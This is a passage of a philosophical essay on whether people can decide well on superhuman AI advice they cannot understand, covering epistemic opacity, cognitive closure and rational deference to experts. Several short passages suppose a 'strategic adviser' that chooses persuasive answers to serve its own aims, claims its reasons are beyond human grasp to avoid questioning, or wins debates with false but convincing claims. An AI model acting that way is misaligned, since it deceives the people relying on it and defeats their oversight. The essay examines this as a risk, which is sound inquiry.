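# Can People Decide Well on Advice They Cannot Understand? Human Comprehension as a Limit under Superhuman AI

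## What it means for advice to exceed human understanding

Superhuman advice is a recommendation or claim from a system whose judgement in its domain is better than any human's. Chess players have had such advice for years. Matthew Carter recounts in *The Legibility Problem* that the World Computer Chess Championship ended in October 2024 because people could no longer beat the top programs and the organisers saw no research value in stronger ones. Players still study the engines' moves, including moves that make no sense to them. A newer and narrower example comes from mathematics. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for algorithms, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, where the textbook method of 1969 needs 49. Kevin Meyer writes in *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why* that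 mathematicians had tried for 56 years to eliminate that one multiplication.

People have limited time, memory and intelligence, so there is a limit to what they can comprehend. That limit also restricts how well they can decide only if they must understand reasons to make good use of them. In the extreme case, someone who always follows a flawless adviser's recommendations will choose as well as the adviser does, and may understand nothing. But he needs some way to tell a flawless adviser from a merely confident one, and he cannot do it by inspecting reasons he doesn't understand. Deciding well therefore requires both picking the option that in fact serves one's ends and having good grounds for picking it, which a lucky guesser lacks.

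### A theorem, a drug and a reform

A conclusion can be far easier to understand than the reasons for it. In *Opacity thought through*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2021) gives the example of a climate simulation that predicts a 0.44-metre rise in average sea level over some period. Any harbour engineer can build a wall to suit that number, even though nobody can redo by hand the computation that produced it.

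The same split appears in mathematics. Suppose a machine outputs a billion-step proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Mathematicians understand the theorem, which takes up one line, but a reader who checked one step of the proof a second, eight hours a day, would need about 95 years to finish. Anyone who hasn't checked the proof must decide whether to build on the result.

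Medicine has long had treatments that work for unknown reasons. Millions of people have taken metformin for diabetes over more than 70 years, and as Carter points out, researchers still do not fully understand how it acts. Meyer gives the older example of James Lind, who showed in 1747 that citrus fruit stopped scurvy, almost two centuries before anyone could explain the effect by vitamin C. A recent example is rentosertib, a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. AI systems chose its biological target and designed its molecule, and in June 2025 Insilico Medicine published promising results from a mid-stage trial. Carter cautions, however, that metformin came out of a long human effort that ran from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials, so people knew a great deal about it without fully understanding how it acts. A molecule found by an AI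 system may not have that history behind it.

Suppose the machine recommends a reform of a society's institutions, such as a different way of electing a parliament or different rules about who may own land. The instruction may be easy to understand, but the reasons for it would have to cover how millions of people react over decades, and people already disagree about what would count as success. Meyer reports that the essayist Mikael Huuhtanen contrasts such advice with a cure. A sick person's own body tests the cure, whereas a society can check the reform only by living with the consequences.

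### Comprehension, verification and deference

For the purpose of making decisions, comprehending a claim means following why it holds well enough to apply the reasons to a new case. For example, a ship's surgeon who knows only that citrus works against scurvy cannot tell whether juice boiled down for a long voyage will work too. The surgeon could predict that it would work less well, before any sailor showed symptoms, by also knowing that citrus works because it contains vitamin C and that heat destroys vitamin C.

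Verifying a claim means establishing that it is correct by a procedure that need not show why. AlphaEvolve's result is a clear example. A patient student can multiply out the 48 products and confirm that they give the right answer, but by Meyer's account DeepMind's own researchers cannot explain why 48 are enough. So people can fail to understand a result even when the whole argument is available and short enough to check.

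Every procedure verifies a particular claim, which people can easily mistake for a larger one. Beisbart distinguishes checking that a computer has solved a model's equations correctly from checking that the model describes the real world accurately. The figure of 0.44 metres could be the correct solution to the equations and still be the wrong height for the wall if the model is inaccurate.

Deference is believing or doing something because an adviser says so, without judging the reasons oneself. It need not be blind, since a patient who takes a pill on her doctor's word may have excellent grounds for trusting the doctor, even though she has no grounds of her own for taking the pill. People often combine deference with verification. A mathematician who accepts a theorem because a computer has checked the proof, for example, is deferring to the people who built and tested the checking program.

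### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys popularized the term "epistemically opaque" in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which distinguishes a weaker sense from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to whether its result is justified. In the stronger sense, a process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements.

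A single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque, and a process can be essentially opaque even if each element could be known on its own. For example, nobody can know all the additions in a simulation, though each one is easy. Humphreys calls simulations essentially opaque because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them in practice. By "impossible" he therefore means impossible given human speed and lifespan. He need not claim cognitive closure, which is the inability in principle of a kind of mind to reach the true theory of something.

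The weaker kind of opacity can go away. San Pedro observes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it depends on what the agent happens to know, so the same process may be opaque to her at one time and transparent later, and more opaque to her than to a colleague. He argues that opacity therefore comes in degrees, and that the agent's capacities set a minimum that study cannot reduce. The other causes that Alvarado (2021) surveys in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* are lack of technical skill and failure to follow good practice. Training and better habits can address those causes, but they can't change the agent's nature.

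Beisbart thinks the definition itself is unclear, because it fails to apply however a simulation is divided. If the pieces are large, such as the state of the model at a given moment, a scientist can know the outcome of each one, so the simulation is no longer opaque. If the pieces are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to fix this by counting a process as opaque when people cannot survey every step of the justification, which Beisbart takes to mean that they cannot check its correctness by hand. He accepts that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks there is more to opacity. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This amendment is useful for someone who has to act on advice, because a person can check every line without understanding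 the result, and leaving out detail sometimes makes it easier to understand.

Opacity also depends on how much time the decision-maker has. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates opacity as the inability to survey the steps between input and output quickly enough for the decision-maker or responsible agent. Under this definition, a process that takes ten years to audit is opaque to a minister who must sign on Friday.

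Human minds, too, are often opaque to one another in this sense, and partly to themselves, as *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, points out. A physician who looks at a patient and feels that something is wrong may be unable to list the steps that led her there, and hospitals listen to her anyway. Opacity alone is therefore hardly a sufficient reason to refuse advice. But people who doubt a human expert can usually ask another of the same rank for a second opinion. Humphreys observed in 2009 that science was losing this option in a growing number of fields, which now had "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". The resulting problem, which he called the anthropocentric predicament, is how humans can understand and evaluate methods that transcend their own abilities. It arises in what he called the hybrid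 scenario, where machines do part of the work and people still have to use the results. In a fully automated science, one could disregard human abilities.

### Length, difficulty, concepts and aims

Advice may be beyond human understanding simply because the reasoning is too long. A billion-step proof, for example, might be trivial at every step. More readers help with length, at least up to a point, because they can divide the steps among themselves.

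Dividing an argument among many checkers helps less when the argument is difficult than when it is long. Readers may be unable to understand even a short argument because each step demands more insight than they have, or because they must hold too many considerations in mind at once. There is no obvious way to divide a single hard idea. Clerks could each confirm their own portion of a proof without any of them understanding why the theorem is true.

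A deeper obstacle is that people may lack the concepts they need. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of computer tape. People already have those two concepts from elsewhere, but Humphreys adds that some simulations of many interacting agents produce large-scale patterns for which scientists must introduce new descriptions. Carter expects more of this from AI systems that do science, whose findings may come in concepts that do not map onto human ones.

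Huuhtanen, as Meyer relates it, compares people receiving advice from an advanced AI to his dog. The dog can watch him use a phone and learn that he takes his headphones off before a walk, but it will never understand radio or software. It also learns that the vet's building means pain and sometimes relief afterwards, but it cannot grasp microbiology or why a stranger may stick a needle into it. The dog has "reliability without understanding", and Huuhtanen suggests that an advanced AI might put people in the same position, able to test and use knowledge that lies beyond any concept their minds can represent. More time would not help the dog, though it could help a person whose only difficulty is the length of an explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the dog's owner decides on the vet visit, while people who receive superhuman advice must still decide for themselves whether to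 accept it.

People can follow a plain instruction without understanding the reasons for it, as a patient does when taking a prescribed pill. If the instruction itself depends on a concept they lack, even deferring becomes difficult, because nobody can deliberately carry out an order without some idea of what would count as carrying it out.

An adviser's aims can be hidden even when everything else about its advice is clear. Its argument may be short, easy and in familiar words, but chosen because it persuades. A strategic adviser is one that chooses its answers partly to serve its own aims. The damage it can do depends on what people can verify. If they can check that a proof is correct, the adviser's aims don't matter, but a patient who takes an untested drug on an adviser's word is depending on what that adviser wants.

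The theorem is unreadable mainly because of its length, and perhaps also its difficulty. The drug may have no explanation to follow, since the adviser might not have one either. Meyer remarks that when nobody understood how willow bark, the old remedy for pain and fever, worked, nobody was left behind. The reform could involve all four obstacles.

### What might set the limit

Carter comes close to saying that comprehension is the limit. He argues that discoveries must become therapies, materials and policies before they help anyone, and that people must take them through laboratories, clinics and regulators. He concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". He grants that legibility is a matter of degree and that nobody yet knows how much of it action requires, so his position allows for metformin, but much less for a reform in terms that no legislator can explain.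 His argument depends on whether people must interpret a result to use it, or need only know what to do.

The limit might instead be people's ability to verify advice. Philosophers of simulation have mostly taken this view. Beisbart notes that they have rarely disputed that simulations are opaque, and that several, including Durán and Formanek, have argued that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge. On this view, people may accept the theorem once they have a sound check of the proof, and the drug once they have good trials, however little they understand of either. The reform is a harder case, because defenders of this view have to say how much of what matters people can check before it is too late to reverse the reform.

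A third possibility is that deciding well depends entirely on trust in the adviser's aims. Huuhtanen's dog does well at the vet's, without comprehension and without running any trial, because its owner chose a competent vet and wants the dog to live. If people could be sure that a far more capable adviser wanted what they want, they might accept even the reform on its word. Without that assurance, the adviser could exploit whatever they had failed to check. This answer therefore requires some way to establish the aims of an adviser whose reasoning people cannot follow.

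The last possible answer is that there is no fixed limit. Opacity in Humphreys's weaker sense changes with what people know. He says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. People once knew only that the cure for scurvy worked, and schoolbooks now explain why. Carter writes that today's top chess grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study engine lines so extensively, even though they still don't understand much of how engines play. He wants institutions to build systems solely to explain what other systems discover, as a "translation layer" between machine science and human science. This answer differs from the first on whether such a layer could always be built, which depends on whether the human mind can acquire every concept the explanations would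 need.

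## Arguments that some truths lie beyond the human mind

A mathematician has too little time to read a billion-step proof. Some philosophers argue that people could not understand certain other truths even with unlimited time. Their usual example is consciousness. Brains produce experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the sight of yellow, and nobody can explain how. Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, argues that there is an ordinary scientific explanation, no more miraculous than the one for how the liver makes bile, but that people cannot reach it because of the kind of mind they have.

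### What closure requires

McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure to a problem is relative when some other kind of mind could solve it, and absolute when no possible mind could. Armadillos are only relatively closed to elementary arithmetic, since humans can do it. Only relative closure matters for superhuman advice, because the adviser couldn't solve a problem that no possible mind could solve.

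In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry find three conditions in McGinn's position for a mind to be closed to something. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. The limit of the visible universe doesn't count, because no creature in our location could observe what lies beyond it, however clever it was. Pure chance doesn't count either, because even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty an event that depends on it. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, which rules out a shortage of time, money or interest. Third, it must be complete, so that the closed mind cannot arrive at a true theory of the thing at all.

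Much superhuman advice that people cannot understand would not meet these conditions. If a proof is merely too long, the obstacle is time. If nobody can forecast the results of a new voting system because they depend on accidents, the adviser can't either.

### From monkeys to people

McGinn takes closure seriously mainly because of an analogy with animals. He argues that some animal minds cannot represent some real properties. For example, a monkey cannot represent the property of being an electron (Vlerick and Boudry retell this with a dog). Human minds, he adds, are also biological products with their own strengths and blind spots, so there are probably real properties that humans cannot represent either.

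The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He argues that the same inborn structure that lets children learn a human language makes other possible languages unlearnable for them. He expects the "science-forming faculty", his name for the abilities people use in science, to have limits for the same reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness and argued for it without relying on evolution. In his view, every finite thinking system has an internal structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that humans cannot think. If he is right, there are also thoughts that a superhuman adviser cannot think, though perhaps different ones.

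In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel bases his version of the argument on realism, the view that the world is the way it is whether or not anyone can conceive of it. He imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never learn the theory of relativity. Similarly, there might be beings who understand things that the rest of us could never learn. But Nagel is more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness, and suggests that people might develop a new, objective vocabulary for describing experiences.

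Few people would dispute that monkeys cannot think about electrons. The second premise, that humans and monkeys share an origin, supports the conclusion that some truths are beyond humans too only if that origin is relevant to the limit. Erhan Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, illustrates relevance with two books whose covers have a similar colour. If one is worth reading, the similar covers are hardly a reason to think the other is too. Humans and monkeys both evolved, but humans also have language, writing, instruments and universities, and any of these might free them from the monkey's limits.

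Evolutionary arguments can support either side. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection is economical, so our ancestors would not have evolved the brainpower to understand the whole universe if they could reproduce without it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) respond in *The end of science?* with a thought experiment in which alien anthropologists visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens find creatures that have only dealt with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and report that these creatures will never understand curved space-time. The human brain has changed little since then, yet physicists now routinely work with curved space-time. The tasks a brain evolved for are therefore a poor guide to what a person can eventually learn.

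In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, McGinn also compares the brain to the heart. Nobody expects the heart to do everything, and parts of the brain, such as the visual cortex, are specialised too. But specialised parts can form a general system. Each circuit in a computer does one small job, and together the circuits can run any program that fits in memory. Diana Pérez also finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive where they rely on the mind being made of separate modules.

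The word "probably" in the conclusion is also too strong. Demircioğlu compares the analogy with an argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who inferred that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in being lit by the sun and having moons. Such an argument makes a hypothesis worth taking seriously without making it likely. In a companion paper, *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu adds that realism alone is enough to show that closure is possible. But realism doesn't show that any property is closed to humans, or which one. So someone who receives baffling advice learns nothing from the monkey analogy about whether she is capable of understanding it.

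### Understanding by parts and laws

To show that there is in fact something people cannot understand, McGinn has to explain what their minds do and why it fails in a given case. He calls whatever property of the brain explains consciousness P, and tries to rule out every way of coming to understand it. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. People can observe the brain with their senses, but only as an object in space, with a shape, a colour and a texture, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make its link to experience understandable.

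That leaves inference, which scientists have used to discover things they cannot see. McGinn argues that people form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe. They conceive of a molecule, for instance, as a very small object of a familiar kind. He concludes that inference from physical observations of the brain never leads people to P, because they need only more physical properties to explain those observations.

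In a later book, *Problems in philosophy* (1993), McGinn proposed a general account called Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings, or CALM. He conjectured that people understand a thing by analysing it into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine. This works well for liquids, since the behaviour of molecules explains why water flows. McGinn holds that it fails for consciousness because experiences are not assembled from neurons in this way. He thinks it also fails for the self, meaning, free will and knowledge, and that this is why philosophers have made so little progress on them.

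The CALM conjecture may well describe how people prefer to think, but it has less support as a limit on what they can know. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis call it speculative and say that it has little connection with current cognitive science. Quantum mechanics also seems to contradict it. Two particles can be entangled, so that a description of the pair contains more than separate descriptions of each particle. If physicists understand entanglement, people can understand something that is not just the sum of its parts, and CALM is false. If physicists don't understand it, they still have a very accurate theory of it, so CALM does not limit what people can find out.

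Demircioğlu raises a different difficulty in the companion paper. McGinn's argument requires P to be non-spatial, because otherwise the senses might lead to it. But McGinn calls Descartes's theory of the mind supernatural, apparently because it explained thought by something outside space. By the same standard, a non-spatial P is not an ordinary scientific property. McGinn's reason for thinking that people cannot reach the scientific answer is therefore also a reason to doubt that there is one. This makes consciousness a doubtful example of a truth that a better mind could know and report.

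McGinn says that more intelligence would not solve the problem. He argues that our descendants could have far larger brains and still fail if they kept forming concepts from perception and introspection. If this is right, an adviser could outdo every human at mathematics and medicine and still be unable to grasp P, the property of the brain that he thinks explains consciousness. Its track record in those fields would be weak evidence of what it knows about consciousness.

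### Whether language removes the limit

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel both think the analogy with animals fails because people have language. Dennett recalls a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. No real hippopotamus could think that, but Dennett suggests that a hippopotamus able to say it was thinking anything at all could probably think it too. People can in principle understand every sentence of their language, including those nobody has yet uttered. Dennett also imagines the Library of Babel, which holds every possible book. One volume must be the best account of consciousness that fits into 500 pages of short English sentences. He suggests that people who can understand all its sentences could also understand the book.

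McGinn says that people understand the problem of consciousness but can never understand its solution. Kriegel considers this incoherent, for reasons that Juraj Bevandić lays out in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (2017). Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but she must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that possible answers define a question, and that possible solutions similarly define a problem. A person who could not understand anything that would count as a solution would therefore not fully understand the problem. Rats, which cannot understand trigonometry, are not a counterexample because they are not puzzled by it either.

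Dennett's argument infers too quickly that a reader who can understand a book's sentences can understand the book. McGinn points out in *Cognitive Closure Generalized* that sentences easily become too long or involved to understand, and he treats the ability to follow an argument as having its own limits. A reader can understand every short sentence in a 500-page book and still fail to follow its argument. Dennett also assumes that English can express the concepts the answer needs. Even if the library contains the right book, it also contains a vast number of others that differ from it by a few words, so a reader would need some way to tell which one to believe.

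Kriegel's argument depends on the word "fully". A child who asks why the sky is blue knows roughly what sort of thing an answer would be, but she can't follow the physics. She could learn the physics later, so McGinn also imagines a mind that never gets past the difficulty. He calls it a Humean mind, after the philosopher David Hume, because all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived. A Humean mind could notice that the pressure of a gas in a closed container rises with its temperature, and could wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. Perhaps it doesn't fully understand its own question, as Kriegel would say, but it understands enough to be puzzled and want an answer.

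Demircioğlu grants that people can ask about any property, since a question can be as simple as "What is the property that physicists call space-time?" He then distinguishes two kinds of closure. Linguistic closure occurs when a mind cannot grasp a property because doing so requires understanding questions about it that the mind cannot understand. In non-linguistic closure, whether the mind can understand such questions is irrelevant.

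Demircioğlu argues that some animal closure is non-linguistic. Dennett concedes that a chimpanzee may readily grasp what a dog cannot, though neither can put questions into words. Something besides language must explain that difference, and acquiring language would not necessarily remove it. By analogy, humans could also have non-linguistic closure. Nagel's example of people with a mental age of nine fits this reply well, since they speak fluently but cannot learn relativity. The argument shows only that human closure is possible, which is all Demircioğlu claims for the analogy.

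Language lets people hold beliefs about things they cannot conceive of. McGinn notes in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (2021) that someone can believe on general grounds that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall, without having met him or knowing anything else about him. In the same way, a person could believe that whatever property the machine has labelled P explains consciousness, without having any conception of P. She could then defer to the machine by repeating the claim, acting on simple instructions that follow from it and asking for more, but she could not work out for herself what else would be true if the claim were.

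### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that any mind could explain. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one simple kind of machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out every computation that any other such machine can. If thinking is a form of computation, a more powerful mind differs only in speed and storage, and people can add both to their own minds with paper and computers. Deutsch compares believing in truths that only nonhuman minds could ever explain to believing in the supernatural.

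In a more cautious comparison, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which have rigid limits, while humans with their culture are like a universal computer, limited only by tasks that require infinite resources.

A person making a decision has limited resources, and checking even a billion-step proof would take her longer than her working life. She could have a computer check it, but she would still be relying on a result whose derivation she hasn't followed.

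Patience would not guarantee understanding either, since clerks can check every step of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which some program in the brain could perform. But a program that has to compare thousands of considerations at once may not fit into a human brain, and people who write the considerations down still cannot hold them all in mind together. So even if the human mind is universal in principle, there may be explanations that no actual person could take in during a lifetime.

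McGinn would also object to the premise that all understanding comes from computation. He says that a man blind from birth cannot grasp what an experience of red is like, however rational he is. The man could learn all the physics of light and carry out any calculation about it, but if he still lacks the concept of red, more speed and memory will not give it to him. Deutsch's view therefore depends on whether a mind can acquire every concept by computation, and concepts of experience are the hardest case for it.

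### A true theory that nobody grasps

Vlerick and Boudry think the whole dispute is muddled because "understanding" has two meanings. In the representational sense, people understand a part of the world when they have an accurate and connected set of ideas about it. In the psychological sense, they understand a theory when they grasp it intuitively, even if it is false. A historian can perfectly grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, though it wrongly holds that the sun goes round the earth.

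They call the inability in principle to get an intuitive grasp of a true theory psychological closure. Their charge against McGinn is equivocation, or sliding from one meaning of a word to another. He reports that the link between brain and experience seems eerie and that the head spins when one thinks about it, which is evidence of psychological closure. He concludes that people cannot have the true theory, which is a claim about representation. Since each kind of understanding can be present or absent, they distinguish four predicaments:

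| Can people reach the true theory? | What do they grasp intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | Vitamin C prevents scurvy |
| No | No true theory, even if someone handed it to them | Brain and consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | A false theory | Philosophers who think they have explained consciousness, according to McGinn |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum superposition, perhaps |

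McGinn overlooks the last combination, in their view, and so treats every lack of grasp as a lack of access.

The charge is fair to only part of McGinn's argument. He discusses how scientists form hypotheses about things they cannot perceive, and he claims that such hypotheses never reach P, which is a claim about access. But he supports this claim by asking readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove their sense of mystery, and predicting that they will fail. Vlerick and Boudry distrust such failures of imagination as evidence. They argue that McGinn has not shown that people can't reach a true theory of consciousness, but they don't claim to have shown that people can.

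Quantum mechanics is their test case for a true theory that people cannot grasp. The theory assigns a number called an amplitude to each way an event can happen. Amplitudes can be negative or complex (involving the square root of minus one). To get the probability of the event, a physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the result. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. If one route is blocked, the probability that the particle arrives is ¼. If both are open, the amplitudes add up to zero and the particle never arrives. The arithmetic is simple, and experiments confirm predictions of this kind, but it is much harder to explain how opening a second route could stop the particle from arriving.

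The physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", yet physicists use it every day. They do not agree on what a quantum state is. Most describe it as a vector, a kind of list of amplitudes, but Boudry, Vlerick and Edis point out that physicists can make the same predictions with a different mathematical object, which resembles a table of probabilities except that some entries are negative.

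A person who receives superhuman advice might likewise have a true theory that she can state but not grasp. If she has only a printed theory from a machine and can't derive anything from it, she is much worse off than physicists are with quantum mechanics. Physicists can apply quantum mechanics to new cases, so they comprehend much of it in the sense that matters for decisions, even if it never feels natural. They also built the theory themselves and know how each part has fared in experiments. Vlerick and Boudry say that to represent something is to translate it into an intelligible medium. Symbols that no one can use don't meet that standard, so she has access to the theory only as she would to a book in a language she can't read.

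McGinn thinks the mystery would vanish if God offered us P "on a plate", but he adds that this is impossible because we could not form the concept of P. In *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*, Demircioğlu defends a related argument of McGinn's about bats. Bats find their way by echoes, and a theory of how their brains produce the resulting experiences would contain a concept of those experiences. People would need that concept to understand the theory, but they can't have the experiences, and reading the theory wouldn't supply the concept. The theory might still fully explain how the experiences arise. A superhuman adviser could therefore honestly claim to have an explanation that it couldn't give to anyone.

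Vlerick and Boudry go further and say that intuitive grasp is irrelevant to scientific knowledge. Intuition is a poor test of truth, since Ptolemy's astronomy felt natural for centuries. But in a later paper with Edis, they call experts' intuitions vital for research beyond textbook problems. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while an expert can estimate an answer before working it out and often senses that a conclusion is wrong before finding the error. People who lack these intuitions may be able to use a theory and still miss its mistakes, which is a serious weakness when someone else has supplied the theory.

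### Tools, colleagues and the swamp

Experts' intuitions are also evidence that psychological closure can weaken. Physicists acquire these intuitions through years of practice and through analogies, which can build on one another. People once found it hard to believe that the earth goes round the sun. Newton made orbits easier to picture by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later pictured the atom as a small solar system. Rutherford's analogy eventually broke down, but by then it had helped students towards a better theory.

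Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that people extend their minds in many other ways. X-ray film and Geiger counters turn things that nobody can sense into things people can see or hear. Writing extends memory, and computer models let climate scientists work with systems that no unaided brain could follow. Researchers also divide the work among themselves. Detecting the Higgs boson particle took thousands of people, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery, but the community does. Since people can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, Boudry and his colleagues conclude that believers in closure bear the burden of proving that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, could bring people closer to an answer.

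Proving that no future tool could help people understand a given truth is a heavy burden, and perhaps an unfair one, because nobody can survey tools that don't exist yet. For the same reason, optimists can't show that tools will always suffice. Their best evidence is the record of past science, which contains the mysteries that people solved. A property that no one can conceive of would not appear in that record as a failure.

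For decisions, it also matters whose mind the tools extend. If a superhuman adviser counts as one of the aids, then humans and the adviser together understand whatever the adviser understands, and closure disappears by definition. But the minister who has to sign the order understands no more than before. Collective understanding has a similar weakness. A physicist who relies on a colleague's part of the Higgs analysis is deferring to that colleague, though she could study that part herself if she had doubts. If a machine supplies a part that no person can learn, nobody in the community has that option.

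Boudry and colleagues expect that the limits of inquiry, if there are any, will feel more like wading into a swamp than hitting a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last and no definite point at which progress stops. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, had remarked that every advance in science makes the next task harder. A gradual slowdown is better for science than a hard limit, because persistence still brings progress. But the difference may matter little to someone who has to decide this year. If an explanation would take three generations of specialists to absorb, she has to act without it, even though people could eventually understand it.

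### What closure would mean for decisions

If people were closed to the reasons behind some superhuman advice, no teacher or translation of machine science into human terms could make those reasons understandable to them. A rule that officials may act only on reasons they can follow would then permanently exclude some good advice. Under the swamp picture, the same rule would only delay that advice, though perhaps for a long time.

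People would also have trouble recognising such cases, because one of Chomsky's mysteries looks just like an unsolved problem to the people trying to solve it. Boudry and colleagues observe that McGinn needs to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind and the mismatch between them to declare consciousness a permanent mystery. A superhuman adviser might know those things better than he does. But if it told people that they could never understand its reasons, they could not check that claim either. A strategic adviser could make the claim to avoid being questioned, so people would do well to ask for the explanation anyway.

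People might still be able to use the advice. McGinn's Humean mind has no concept of a molecule, but it could measure the pressure of a gas at many temperatures, draw up a table and learn never to put a sealed container on a fire. Like the ship's surgeon who doesn't know about vitamin C, it would not know in advance where its rule stops working. A gas that is cold and compressed enough turns into a liquid, and the Humean mind would discover this only by measurement, perhaps after relying on the table where it no longer applied.

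Even if correct, McGinn's argument would not show that people are unable to understand the reasons for any particular theorem, drug or reform. The subjects on his list are consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. A drug acts through molecules that combine according to laws, which is the kind of thing he thinks people understand well. The effects of a reform arise from the behaviour of a great many people, and they may be very hard to explain without being beyond human understanding.

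Closure would do the most harm where people also could not check the result. Farmers and legislators, for example, have to decide how to treat fish and insects without knowing which of them feel pain. A superhuman adviser might give them a correct list. A patient can see whether a drug has made her better, but McGinn holds that nobody can observe consciousness by examining a brain or watching behaviour. If he is right, and P is out of reach as well, no one could check the list, and the legislators would have to accept or reject it based on their reasons for trusting the adviser.

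## When it is rational to believe an adviser one cannot check

Legislators given an AI's list of the animals that feel pain could not follow the reasons for it or test it. People are in a similar position with most of what they believe. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, but few have read the studies or could judge them. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that such beliefs can be rational, and that trying to do without them would make a person less rational.

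### Relying on other people's evidence

Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig holds that B may then rationally believe the claim too. B's reasons are about A, for example that she has spent years on careful research into the question. He can have such reasons even if he has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and cannot judge or understand A's evidence. Hardwig says that he himself believes in relativity, although he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

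If it were irrational to believe experts one cannot check, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Studying harder would not solve this, because a person can become an expert on only a few subjects. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, most of her beliefs would rest on crude and untested reasons. Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself.

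Scientists, including the physicists who detected the Higgs boson, depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes an earlier particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

Hardwig requires every chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the chains end with various people, each of whom can vouch for part of the result. With superhuman advice, they would end with the machine. B would also find it harder to choose whom to believe. To check an expert, a layperson usually has to ask other experts, as a patient does when she asks her family doctor about a cardiologist. If no human understands the adviser's work, B needs another kind of reason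 to trust it.

Hardwig denies that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when the layperson learns about the expert. Ben Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Almassi's view is more useful for making decisions. If a diagnostic system answers "yes" more often when patients have the disease than when they don't, its answer is evidence about the patient, even for a doctor who doesn't know how the system works.

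### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Contrary to Hardwig, Alvin Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. She could consider their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. Much of this evidence is unavailable when no human understands the adviser.

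An adviser's arguments are the first evidence a novice loses the ability to judge. Even with human experts, Goldman says, a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point a rival makes, while the rival leaves the expert's points unanswered, and infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. To use this method on a superhuman adviser, a novice would need a rival capable of raising good objections, probably another machine. She would then be judging a debate in which both sides might be able to make false claims sound right without her noticing.

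Agreement among experts is evidence only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to his word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Probability theory makes this exact. Suppose the novice has already taken account of one expert's opinion, and a second expert agrees. She should multiply her odds that the claim is true by this fraction:

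P(the second expert agrees, if the first is right) ÷ P(the second expert agrees, if the first is wrong)

For a follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. The odds also stay the same if the second expert agrees only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

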